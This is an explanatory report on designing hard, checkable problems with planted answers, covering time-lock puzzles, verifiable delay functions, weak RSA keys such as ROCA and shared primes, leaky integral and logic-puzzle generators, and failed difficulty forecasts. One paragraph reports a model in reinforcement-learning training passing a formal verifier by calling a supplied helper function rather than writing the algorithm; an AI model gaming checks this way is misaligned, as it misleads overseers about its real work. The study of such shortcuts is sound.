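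The Block reports that Anthropic said the other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. CIRG agrees that the papers strengthen the theoretical case for these lattices. Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes of either kind. This failure is stronger evidence of security if the company tried hard, and CIRG asks AI laboratories to publish what they attempted, what withstood their attacks and how much effort they made.

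Structure saves space and time, which matters when billions of devices exchange keys. A researcher who sends a few hundred problems to an AI system can do without those savings, because an unstructured table for 512 unknowns with ML-KEM's modulus takes up less than 400 kilobytes. Using an unstructured table also avoids the new algorithm and keeps the test closer to the problem covered by Regev's theorem.

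### Why a claimed attack can be hard to check

Nobody can run the quantum attack, even on a small example, because no suitable quantum computer exists. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits made this point to the Wall Street Journal, according to Free Press Journal. With HAWK, anyone could run the code and see whether it produced a working key, but the new claim depends entirely on its proof. Anthropic also published a formal version of the main claims in Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that the formal statements don't necessarily match every claim in the papers.

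An earlier quantum attack on lattices failed at this stage. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain ratios of modulus to error. Combined with Regev's theorem, the algorithm would have given approximate solutions to shortest-vector problems in all lattices, with or without structure. Its consequences would have been much wider than those of Anthropic's result. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. Chen said he didn't know how to fix it and that the claim no longer held. The estimates for LWE didn't change, but until the error was found even specialists couldn't say whether those estimates were right.

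## Can a problem be made to take a fixed time however many machines work on it?

Nobody can fix the time exactly, because computers run at different speeds. But a problem's maker can fix the number of steps and arrange them so that, as far as anyone knows, each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Extra machines then help very little.

Using more machines shortens a search for a hash input or a secret key. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message, such as a sealed auction bid, so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. They considered using a key short enough to find by trial and error, but rejected the idea because a thousand computers, each trying different keys, could finish a thousand times sooner, and because even on one computer the search time would depend on luck. Their time-lock puzzle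 avoids both problems.

### Squaring in order

The maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get N, and chooses a number of steps t. The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N. The final result is

2^(2^t) mod N.

The maker combines this number with a secret message and publishes the combination, so anyone who computes the number can recover the message. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a solver can't divide the squarings among machines.

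The maker has a shortcut because, by Euler's theorem, 2 raised to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. The maker can divide the huge exponent 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) and raise 2 to the remainder, which is much smaller.

For example, suppose N = 7 × 11 = 77 and t = 10. Then (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the maker only has to compute 2^4 = 16. The solver, who doesn't know the factors, starts from 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16.

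With a 2,048-bit N and 80 trillion steps, the shortcut takes about 2,100 squarings. Doubling the number of steps adds only about one squaring for the maker but doubles the solver's work.

The small example is flawed because its results repeat every four steps. A solver who sees the 4 return after the fifth squaring can stop and find the tenth result among those already computed. Rivest and colleagues note that a puzzle's maker can choose primes that guarantee a long cycle, but that large random primes will almost certainly give one anyway.

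### The puzzle that was meant to last 35 years

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule, to be opened when someone solved a time-lock puzzle called LCS35. Rivest wanted the puzzle to last another 35 years. *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* explains how he chose the number of squarings needed to solve it. He estimated that a computer running a Java program could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, or 94.6 billion in the first year. He expected computers to get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. On those assumptions, a solver who kept moving to the latest machine would need 35 years to do the required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, or about 80 trillion.

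Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished the computation on 15 April 2019. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) says it took three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* says three and a half years. Fabrot used an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary desktop processor, and GMP, a free library for arithmetic with large numbers. A team called Cryptophage, led by Simon Peffers, finished on 10 May after only two months of computing. It used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task, and a new squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University.

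Rivest's figures and the two running times imply these speeds:

| | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's starting point, 1999 | 3,000 | 840 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2016 | 53,000 | 48 years |
| Fabrot, 2016 to 2019 | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage, 2019 | 15 million | 2 months |

Nobody found a shortcut, and both solvers did all the squarings. But Rivest had overestimated how long a single squaring would take. When Fabrot started, his computer was already about 15 times faster than the forecast for that year. Part of this gap was probably there from the start, since a Java program in 1999 would have been slower than carefully written machine code on the same computer.

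Cryptophage's success also weakens an argument from the original paper. Rivest and colleagues had expected solving times to vary little, because the hardware that individuals could buy was nearly as fast as that of large intelligence agencies. But the FPGA was about 20 times faster than Fabrot's desktop computer, because it did many parts of each multiplication at the same time, the one kind of parallelism that the puzzle allows. Jane Street's *Really Low Latency Multipliers and Cryptographic Puzzles* notes that anyone could rent a $5,000 FPGA card from Amazon for less than $3 an hour, or under $4,500 for two months.

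This kind of speedup still has some limit. In *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, a post to the GMP mailing list, Åberg (2019) imagined a chip that could complete one squaring per cycle of a 4-gigahertz clock. Such a chip would solve the whole puzzle in about five and a half hours. Another member of the list doubted that anyone could build one for 2,048-bit numbers.

Rivest replaced LCS35 with a puzzle called CSAIL2019. Solving it takes 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and N has 3,072 bits instead of about 2,048. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years, or until at least 2034. Finishing in 15 years would require averaging 150 million squarings a second, ten times Cryptophage's speed, on longer numbers. The puzzle was still unsolved in December 2023, according to Gribok,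 Pasca and Langhammer (2023), who were working on FPGA designs for it.

The new puzzle also comes with easier versions. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) explains that Rivest will accept solutions for 2^28 squarings, 2^29 and so on up to 2^55. The easiest should take a desktop computer minutes. These 28 versions and the full puzzle form a scale, with each level requiring twice as many squarings as the last.

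### What the proofs cover

Anyone who factors N can use the maker's shortcut, so a fast factoring algorithm or a large quantum computer would break all of these puzzles. Nobody has proved that a solver who can't factor N has to do the squarings one by one.

*Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, by Rotem and Segev, proves that speeding up repeated squaring modulo N is as hard as factoring N for generic-ring algorithms. These algorithms can add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers modulo N and test whether two of them are equal, but they can't look at the numbers' digits. If such an algorithm starts from a random number x and often finds the result of t squarings in fewer than t rounds of arithmetic, the paper shows how to turn it into a fast factoring algorithm. This holds even if the algorithm uses polynomially many processors in parallel and spends polynomial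 time preparing before it receives x.

One round of multiplication can produce x², two rounds x⁴, and three rounds x⁸. Each round can at most double the highest exponent, however many processors take part, so fewer than t rounds can't produce x^(2^t) as a formula. An algorithm that gets the right number in fewer rounds must be using a different formula that happens to agree with the correct one modulo N. If the two formulas agree often, comparing them reveals a factor of N.

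Real programs can read a number's digits, which sometimes makes a great difference. Tibor Jager and Jörg Schwenk proved that generic-ring algorithms can't compute the Jacobi symbol, a quantity used in primality testing, unless they can factor N, although an ordinary program computes it easily. Jonathan Katz, Julian Loss and Jiayu Xu proved a similar theorem about squaring in a model that does let algorithms read the digits, but requires them to express their answer as a series of multiplications. Together the two theorems make an easy shortcut less likely. Neither limits how fast a chip can do one squaring, which was the part of the LCS35 forecast that failed.

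Repeated hashing is another way to force steps to be done in order. A maker could hash a random string, hash the result, and repeat this a trillion times. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, nobody can skip a step, including the maker, so preparing the answer takes as long as finding it.

Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model*, proved that a puzzle built only from a random oracle can't force a solver to go through far more rounds of queries than the number of queries its maker used. Suppose the maker needs 100 queries to create a puzzle, and an honest solver needs a million queries in a row to solve it. An attacker can run the honest solver's program with invented answers to its queries, then send all those queries to the real oracle at once, replace the invented answers with the true ones, and run the program again. A run can go wrong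 only if it reaches one of the maker's queries whose true answer the attacker hasn't yet learned. The attacker then learns that answer, so at most 100 runs go wrong. If the attacker does 1,000 runs and picks one at random, its answer is nearly as likely to be correct as the honest solver's. The attack may use a billion queries in total, but it takes only 1,000 rounds instead of a million.

The theorem compares the solver's time with the maker's total work, so a maker with many machines can still gain time. The maker picks, say, 10,000 random strings and publishes the first as it is and each of the others masked with a value computed by hashing the previous string many times. The maker knows all the strings from the start and can give each one to a different machine, while the solver has to unmask them in order. If hashing each string takes an hour, 10,000 machines can prepare in one hour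 a puzzle that takes about 14 months to solve. Mahmoody and colleagues proved that a puzzle of this kind is secure in the random-oracle model. It would also remain secure if someone found a fast factoring algorithm.

### Delays that anyone can check

An outsider may have to repeat all the squarings to check an answer to a time-lock puzzle. A verifiable delay function avoids this by providing a short proof that its output is right. The function takes a fixed number of steps, which must be done one after another, and has only one correct output for each input. For example, a lottery could draw its winning numbers by applying a function that takes an hour to closing stock prices. A trader who wanted to rig the draw couldn't work out the effect of a trade before the market closed.

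Boneh, Bünz and Fisch survey two such functions, one by Benjamin Wesolowski and one by Krzysztof Pietrzak, both based on repeated squaring. In Wesolowski's proof, applied to the earlier example, the solver claims that ten squarings of 2 modulo 77 give 16, and the checker replies with a random prime, say 7. Dividing 2^10 by 7 gives 146 with a remainder of 2, so the solver computes 2^146 mod 77, which is 53, and sends it to the checker. The checker then computes 53^7 × 2^2 mod 77 and gets 16, as claimed. Even with trillions of squarings, the checker only has to find the remainder, which is easy, and compute two small powers. To pass the check with a wrong result, a solver would need to find a root modulo N, which seems infeasible without the factors of N.

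These functions need an N whose factors nobody knows, because anyone who kept them could skip the delay. Rotem, Segev and Shahaf show in *Generic-Group Delay Functions Require Hidden-Order Groups* that some secret of this sort is unavoidable for a broad class of constructions. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan rule out verifiable delay functions built only from a random oracle in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model*, so hash functions alone can't replace the secret. A test-maker, by contrast, can keep the factors and use them to work out the answers in advance.

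Researchers working on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum tried to avoid secret factors. *MinRoot* (Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari, 2022) proposed a function that repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a public prime. For example, modulo 23, the fifth root of any number is its ninth power, so the fifth root of 2 is 2^9 mod 23 = 6, and 6^5 mod 23 gives back 2. With a prime of about 256 bits, taking a root requires about 250 squarings in a row, but checking it takes three multiplications. The researchers offered bounties for certain research on attacks and suggested weakened versions for others to study.

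The Ethereum Foundation later published an analysis by several groups of cryptographers, who had found a faster way to take the roots. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack, which relies on the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. Modulo 23, the fifth roots of 2 and 3 are 6 and 18, so the fifth root of 6 is 6 × 18 mod 23 = 16. An attacker prepares a table of roots for many small primes. To find the root of a large number, the attacker multiplies it by various known fifth powers until a product factors into primes from the table. Different machines can try different multipliers at the same time, and multiplying the roots in pairs takes only a few rounds.

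People had overlooked this method partly because it is an extremely wasteful way to save a little time. According to *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, researchers had judged the function by its resistance to the usual attacks on hash functions and ciphers, but those attacks have little to do with delay. Researchers also have little experience of how far massive parallelism can speed up basic arithmetic.

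The same trick would be much less useful against a time-lock puzzle. The attacker's table would need the result of t squarings for every small prime, and computing each entry would take as long as solving the puzzle. A table for one N is useless for another, so a test-maker can prevent this attack by using a new N each time.

### What a count of steps measures

Renting more machines lets a solver factor longer semiprimes, but it doesn't help with steps that have to be done in order. At Cryptophage's speed, a solver can do about 2^43 squarings in a week. If an AI system correctly answered a new puzzle of 2^50 squarings within a week by squaring alone, it would need hardware that did each squaring more than 100 times as fast, whatever its budget. More likely, it would have found the factors, discovered a mathematical shortcut, or got the answer from somewhere else. A fast answer is therefore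 much better evidence of a shortcut than a factored semiprime is.

If the solver takes the expected time, though, the result shows very little about its ability. A ScienceBlogs reader compared the new puzzle to a car race and asked what the intellectual challenge was. The same short loop can do 2^28 squarings or 2^55, so a higher level isn't harder in the way a research problem is harder than an exercise.

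A long chain of squarings tests a solver's reliability, because one wrong digit spoils every later result. A solver that averages one error per million squarings has a 37% chance of completing a million correctly, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing ten million. In a message in Åberg's thread, Fabrot thanked GMP's developers because the library had done all 80 trillion squarings without a failure.

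The maker can also find exactly where a solver went wrong, because the shortcut gives the correct result after any number of squarings. If the solver has recorded its intermediate results, the maker can check the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the first error, and so on. For a chain of 80 trillion steps, about 47 checks are enough to find the first mistake.

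## How else do generators give their answers away?

A generator gives its answers away when a quick calculation on the instance reveals more about the answer than the maker intended. The generator's random choices determine which answers occur and which instances go with them, so a solver only needs a method that works on those pairs, even if it fails on every other instance of the same kind.

Suppose a generator picks the answer w with probability P(w), then builds the instance x around it with probability P(x | w). Once a solver sees x, the probability of each possible answer is proportional to P(w) × P(x | w), and either factor can cause a leak. The guessed title of Anthropic's lattice paper is an example of a leak through P(w), because few titles were plausible. The majority vote on naively planted formulas exploits P(x | w), because the clauses agree with the secret assignment too often.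 But this calculation ignores computing time. A product of two primes completely determines its factors, so a leak in that case is anything that makes them quick to find.

### Keys with a common prime

There are so many 512-bit primes that two properly made products of them should never share one. If they do, Euclid's algorithm finds it at once. For example, 11,413 and 12,827 differ by 1,414. Dividing 11,413 by 1,414 leaves a remainder of 101, which divides 1,414 exactly, so both numbers are multiples of 101. Dividing each by 101 gives the other factors, 113 and 127.

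Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012, *Mining Your Ps and Qs*) collected public keys from millions of internet servers and looked for shared primes. Comparing two 1,024-bit keys takes about 15 microseconds, but comparing 11 million keys pair by pair would have taken 30 years, so they multiplied all the keys together instead. For each key N, they divided the product by N², kept the remainder and divided that by N. The result has a common factor greater than 1 with N exactly when N shares a prime with another key. If the keys are 15, 21 and 143, the product is 45,045. Dividing it by 15² leaves a remainder of 45, and 45/15 is 3, which is a factor of 15. The same steps for 143 give 29, which has no factor greater than 1 in common with 143.

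The computation took less than two hours and yielded the private keys of about 64,000 secure web servers, 0.5% of those in the survey. Most were routers, firewalls and similar devices, which often create their keys when someone first switches them on, before they have gathered much randomness. Two devices could start in the same internal state and pick the same first prime. If a clock tick then changed the state of one, their second primes differed. One series of IBM cards chose from only nine primes, so it could produce just 36 different keys. Each weak key could be detected only by comparing it with other keys.

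Hastings, Fried and Heninger note in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* that developers patched the Linux kernel after the disclosure. But in 2016 they could still factor 313,000 of the 81 million keys they examined, according to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*. Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* reports that, in yearly samples of 10 million keys, the number sharing a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021.

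A test-maker can easily make a similar mistake by starting a program's random numbers from a 32-bit seed. The program can then produce only 4.3 billion different instances, however long the primes are, and a solver that has the program can try every seed until it reproduces the published number.

### Primes that follow a pattern

In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, described a flaw, now called ROCA, in a code library that the chipmaker Infineon supplied for smartcards. The random numbers were fine, but the library, probably to save time, only looked for primes of the form

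p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first 39 to 225 primes, depending on the key's length. For keys of the same length, only k and a vary.

The effect is easier to see with a smaller M, such as 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Primes above 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65,537 leave only 12 of these. The product of two primes with remainders among those 12 also leaves one of the 12, so the pattern is visible in the public key. An ordinary key has a one in four chance of matching by accident. For 512-bit keys, where M is the product of the first 39 primes, that chance is about 1 in 2^154.

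To factor a key, an attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder when p is divided by M. A method that Don Coppersmith published in the 1990s can then find the rest of the prime, provided M has at least half as many bits as p. Because the library's M was longer than necessary, Nemec and colleagues could replace it with one of its divisors, for which far fewer values of a are possible. For 2,048-bit keys, this reduced the number of guesses from about 2^255 to 2^34.

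| Key length in bits | Longest time to factor on one processor core |
|---|---|
| 512 | 2 hours |
| 1,024 | 97 days |
| 2,048 | 141 years |
| 3,072 | 3 × 10^25 years |
| 4,096 | 1.3 × 10^9 years |

The 4,096-bit keys are easier to factor than the 3,072-bit ones. The library used the same 971-bit M for 2,048-bit and 3,072-bit keys, but a 1,962-bit M for 4,096-bit keys. The attack needs 768 known bits at 3,072 and 1,024 at 4,096, so an attacker has much more room to choose a convenient divisor of M for the 4,096-bit keys.

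Chips with the flaw had passed two official certification schemes, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices contained them. Without seeing the library's code, they worked out the pattern from a large collection of keys, after noticing that the primes left some remainders more often than others.

Primes can also be too close together. Pierre de Fermat's factoring method, from the 17th century, looks for a square that exceeds N by another square. For N = 8,051, the next square is 90² = 8,100, which exceeds N by 49, or 7². So N = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. The method tries about (q − p)²/(8√N) squares. For two independent 1,024-bit primes this number is almost certainly more than 2^1000, but if the primes agree in their first 512 bits, the first try succeeds. A programmer makes this mistake by drawing one prime at random and taking the next prime as the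 second. In 2022 the security researcher Hanno Böck found keys with close primes on printers from Canon and Fuji Xerox.

### Integrals made backwards

Integrating a function can be very hard, but differentiating one is routine, so a maker can plant an integration problem by choosing a random function and publishing its derivative. If the function is x·sin x, the solver has to integrate sin x + x·cos x.

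Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers on 40 million of these backward problems. They also made forward problems by drawing random functions and keeping those that SymPy, a free algebra program, could integrate. A third generator used integration by parts to derive new integrals from known ones. The models could suggest up to 50 answers to each problem, which a program checked by differentiation.

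| Training problems | Score on backward problems | Score on forward problems |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | 99.7% | 27.5% |
| Forward | 17.2% | 96.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 99.7% | 56.1% |
| All three | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers averaged 21, while forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers averaged 50. A model trained only on backward problems learned that integration usually shortens an expression. It failed on functions as simple as x^5·sin x, whose integral is long and would rarely be drawn at random.

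The answers scored as correct were right, and the forward-trained model did more than imitate SymPy, since it solved some integrals that SymPy could not. But the scores apply only to the generator's own mix of problems. Lample and Charton's model beat the commercial program Mathematica by 99.6% to 84% on 500 backward problems. Forward problems would have favored Mathematica, because an algebra program had already solved all of them.

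Later work found more faults behind the high scores. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) points out that many integrals in the training and test sets were too similar, and *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) adds that all three generators produce many problems that differ only in their coefficients. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) shows that a model with near-perfect test accuracy could integrate two functions separately but fail to integrate their sum.

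### Logic puzzles with a telltale length

A generator can leak its answers even when it doesn't plant them. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used two generators to make puzzles they called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, such as "if B and C are true, then F is true", and the task is to determine whether a certain statement follows. The rule-first generator drew facts and rules at random, then worked out what followed from them. The label-first generator set which statements would be true, then drew facts and rules to match. Both generators could produce every puzzle of the permitted size.

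Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each set. On puzzles that took six steps of reasoning, the model trained on rule-first puzzles got 95.5% right on its own kind but 57.3% on the other, where a coin toss would get 50%. The model trained on label-first puzzles got 99.0% on its own kind and 69.2% on the other. They also set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer applied the rules once, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. BERT was therefore capable of doing better, but training had produced a different method.

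One cue the model had learned was the number of rules in a puzzle. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules more often have the answer "yes". In the rule-first set, "yes" was correct for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues then balanced the answers for every rule count up to 80, which covers about 90% of the puzzles, and retrained the model. Its score on six-step label-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

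Balancing several clues at once quickly becomes impractical. Among rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "yes". Among those that also shared one particular combination of rule count and average rule length, 99.1% did. To get equal numbers of "yes" and "no" puzzles for that combination without shrinking the set, a builder would have to generate about 56 times as many puzzles as needed and discard the rest.

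### Training problems since 2025

Developers now train language models on many generated problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators with adjustable difficulty for this purpose. Some builders try to remove known clues to the answers. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator of logic problems that invents new names for every instance, shuffles the order of statements, and picks at random which premise to corrupt when it makes a statement unprovable.

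Sometimes a problem contains a shortcut. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a model for programs that provably met a formal specification. In some examples, the model called a helper function supplied with the problem instead of writing the algorithm, and the verifier accepted the result. These examples come from only five logged problems, so they don't show how common the shortcut was.

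Computer algebra still has the fault that Lample and Charton found. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) discusses a study of Gröbner bases, which are simplified forms of systems of polynomial equations. The study's generator starts with a simplified system and works backwards to a complicated one, which biases the relative lengths of problems and answers. Most of the main studies in that area also train and test on the same random generators. The survey reports mixed results for another algebraic task. Agents trained on random polynomials clearly beat their rivals on similar polynomials but had a smaller lead on SMT-LIB, a standard benchmark library. A transformer trained on random polynomials generalized to more realistic problems.

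Problems built from their solutions can teach models skills that carry over to other tests. *BenchEvolver* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model change the solution of a programming problem into a harder one, then write a new problem around it. Training an open model on both the new and original problems raised its success rate by 8.7 percentage points on hard LiveCodeBench problems held out from training, and by 8.3 points on the easy part of another benchmark. The method runs a slow brute-force program on each new problem to confirm that the planted solution answers the question as written.

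### Checks for leaks

If an unplanted version of the problem exists, a builder can train a classifier to tell planted and unplanted instances apart. The classifier can succeed even without a leak, because above the satisfiability threshold planted formulas have a solution and nearly all random ones don't. Failure is only weak evidence against a leak, because with 10,000 test instances chance alone shifts the score by about half a percentage point, which could hide a small difference. A classifier limited to local patterns will also miss parity clauses, which Gaussian elimination solves, and one given a single key at a time can't detect primes shared between keys. When no unplanted version exists, as with products of two primes, a builder can still try to predict answers from simple counts, which would have exposed the link between the number of rules and the answer in SimpleLogic.

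Simple attacks take little effort to run, but they detect only weaknesses that people already know. For formulas, they include the majority vote, belief propagation and Gaussian elimination; for products of primes, common divisors and Fermat's method. None of these would have factored a typical ROCA key. Defending against one attack can also make another possible. Some makers assemble primes from smaller parts, partly to resist a known factoring method, and Nemec and colleagues warn that this can introduce new problems.

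Testing on problems from a second generator exposed the faults in both the integrals and the logic puzzles. But two generators may share a clue to the answer, as the SimpleLogic generators did with the number of rules. After training on both kinds of puzzle, BERT scored almost perfectly on both, but only 55.2% on six-step puzzles from a slightly altered label-first generator. A low score can also mean that the second generator's problems are harder. And if nobody can solve the problems, the second generator has to plant its answers too, so it may leave other clues.

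A builder can also compare results at different difficulty settings with what the best known algorithm would achieve on the same computing budget. A solver that factors keys by finding common divisors can handle 2,048-bit keys almost as easily as 512-bit ones, which would stand out immediately. If only 0.5% of instances are weak, however, a test of 200 instances has a 37% chance of including no weak ones. A plausible decline in accuracy can also mislead. On its own rule-first puzzles, BERT's accuracy fell from 99.9% with no reasoning steps to 95.5% with six, much like that of a careful reasoner that makes a mistake in fewer than one step in 100. A solver that beats the prediction may have found a better algorithm instead of a leak, so someone has to examine its method.

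A generator that passes all these checks can still have a shortcut, because each check rules out only the methods it tries, and nobody has proved any generator's instances hard for every solver. For example, Adam Young and Moti Yung showed in 1996 how a program that makes RSA keys can hide an encrypted copy of part of one prime inside the public number. Whoever holds the decryption key can factor the number quickly, but if the encryption is secure, no feasible test on the public numbers can distinguish them from ones generated normally.

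Passing is stronger evidence when many people have tried to break the generator with different methods. A builder can encourage such attempts by publishing the code and keeping only the random choices secret. Infineon didn't publish its library, and at least five years passed before outsiders worked out the pattern in its primes.

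## How wrong have published estimates of difficulty been?

The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 10^16. Experts have also promoted schemes that were later broken within an hour on a single processor core. A few problems, however, have gone unsolved for longer than researchers expected.

| Problem | Published expectation | What happened | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
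| RSA-129 | 1977: 40 quadrillion years for a slightly shorter number | 1994: volunteers factored it in about eight months | Better algorithms |
| Merkle–Hellman knapsack | 1978: about 2^50 steps with 100 numbers | 1982: Shamir found a polynomial-time attack | Structure |
| GGH lattice challenges | 1997: out of reach from about dimension 300 | 1999: Nguyen solved them up to dimension 350 | Structure |
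| LCS35 time-lock puzzle | 1999: 35 years | 2019: a desktop took just over three years, a special chip two months | Hardware and engineering |
| Rainbow, smallest version | As hard as finding a 128-bit AES key | 2022: Beullens needed a weekend on a laptop | Structure |
| SIKE, smallest version | As hard as finding a 128-bit AES key | 2022: Castryck and Decru needed an hour on one core | Structure |
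| 1,024-bit RSA numbers | 2007: the "next hurdle" | Nobody had announced a factorization by early December 2026 | Slower progress than expected |
| Schnorr's factoring method | 2021: 800-bit numbers in under 10^11 operations | Nobody has made it work at that size | The claim was wrong |

A problem can turn out easier than forecast for four main reasons. Hardware may improve faster than expected, or engineers may make the same method run faster by a constant factor. Someone may find a better algorithm of the same general kind, whose running time still climbs steeply with problem size. Or someone may notice structure in the instances that removes the difficulty altogether.

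### RSA-129

In his August 1977 Scientific American column, *A new kind of cipher*, Gardner published a message that the inventors of RSA had encrypted with a 129-digit product of two primes. They offered $100 to the first person to read it. Gardner also gave Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of 125 or 126 digits would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers of the day. The inventors had no proof that a fast method didn't exist, but thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would find one. A year earlier, the mathematician Richard Guy had written that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored ordinary 80-digit numbers before the end of the century.

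About 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines spent just under 220 days collecting relations for the quadratic sieve. The linear algebra took another 45 hours on a parallel computer, and the factors were found on 2 April 1994. The decrypted message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

Atkins, Graff and colleagues, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, tried to reconstruct Rivest's forecast of 40 quadrillion years. He had assumed a machine that could multiply two numbers of this length and take the remainder a billion times a second, which would do about 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications in that time. But Pollard's rho method, probably the fastest with a published analysis in 1977, needs at most 1.3 × 10^32 for a 63-digit factor. Rivest may have written one zero too many, and he couldn't remember how he had got the figure.

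The extra zero made little difference compared with later progress. By 1994 the elliptic curve method had a fair chance of finding the 64-digit factor of RSA-129 after 5 × 10^15 multiplications, which would take two months on Rivest's imaginary machine. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated, and the gain came entirely from better methods.

Faster hardware can't explain the error, because Rivest had assumed more computing power than the volunteers had. Atkins and colleagues rate the machine he assumed at about 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second). They put the volunteers' work at 4,000 to 6,000 mips-years, which averages about 8,000 mips over 220 days. They warn that mips are a poor measure of sieving, which depends heavily on memory speed, but the gap is a factor of several hundred.

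### Easy problems in disguise

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a rival to RSA on the knapsack problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete in general, but easy if each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. To make 23, the solver repeatedly takes the largest number that fits: 14, then 7, then 2.

The owner of a key disguises an easy list of numbers. For example, the owner multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 61, which gives the public list 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. To communicate the choice "first, third and fourth", a sender adds 34, 58 and 55 and sends 147. The owner multiplies 147 by 18 and again keeps the remainder after division by 61, which is 23. This cancels the 17, because 17 × 18 leaves a remainder of 1. The owner then finds which numbers in the easy list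 add up to 23.

Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* explains that lists of about 100 numbers seemed long enough, since the best general algorithms needed on the order of 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. At that size the system could be more than 100 times faster than RSA. But an attacker doesn't have to solve the general problem. In the example, 34 × 18 is 10 × 61 + 2, and 51 × 18 is 15 × 61 + 3. The fractions 10/34 and 15/51 are both about 0.294, close to 18/61, or about 0.295. In a full-sized key, the fractions for the smallest secret numbers agree so closely that few combinations are possible. Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, showed how to find these fractions in polynomial time. An attacker can use them to find a multiplier and a modulus that turn the public list into an easy one, though not necessarily the one the owner started with.

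*Knapsack Code Broken* (dhp, 1982), a newsgroup post from May 1982, reports that Shamir found the attack on 20 April and that variations of the system still seemed secure. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he had collected a $100 prize. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version that repeats the disguise several times, and Ernest Brickell won it in 1984. In the Inquirer article, Leonard Adleman said of factoring that "no breakthroughs have occurred and none are expected". Carl Pomerance had devised the quadratic sieve in 1981, and it was later used to factor RSA-129.

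Shamir broke a particular way of planting answers in knapsack problems. The general knapsack problem is still hard, and Lenstra, in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, corrected some press reports that claimed Shamir had solved it.

The GGH cryptosystem, which Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Shai Halevi proposed in 1997, had a similar weakness. The sender uses the public key to turn a message into a lattice point, then adds or subtracts 3 in each coordinate. The attacker has to find the nearest lattice point, which is NP-hard in general. After many experiments with the known methods, the designers conjectured that the attack was infeasible from about dimension 300, and published challenges in dimensions 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400.

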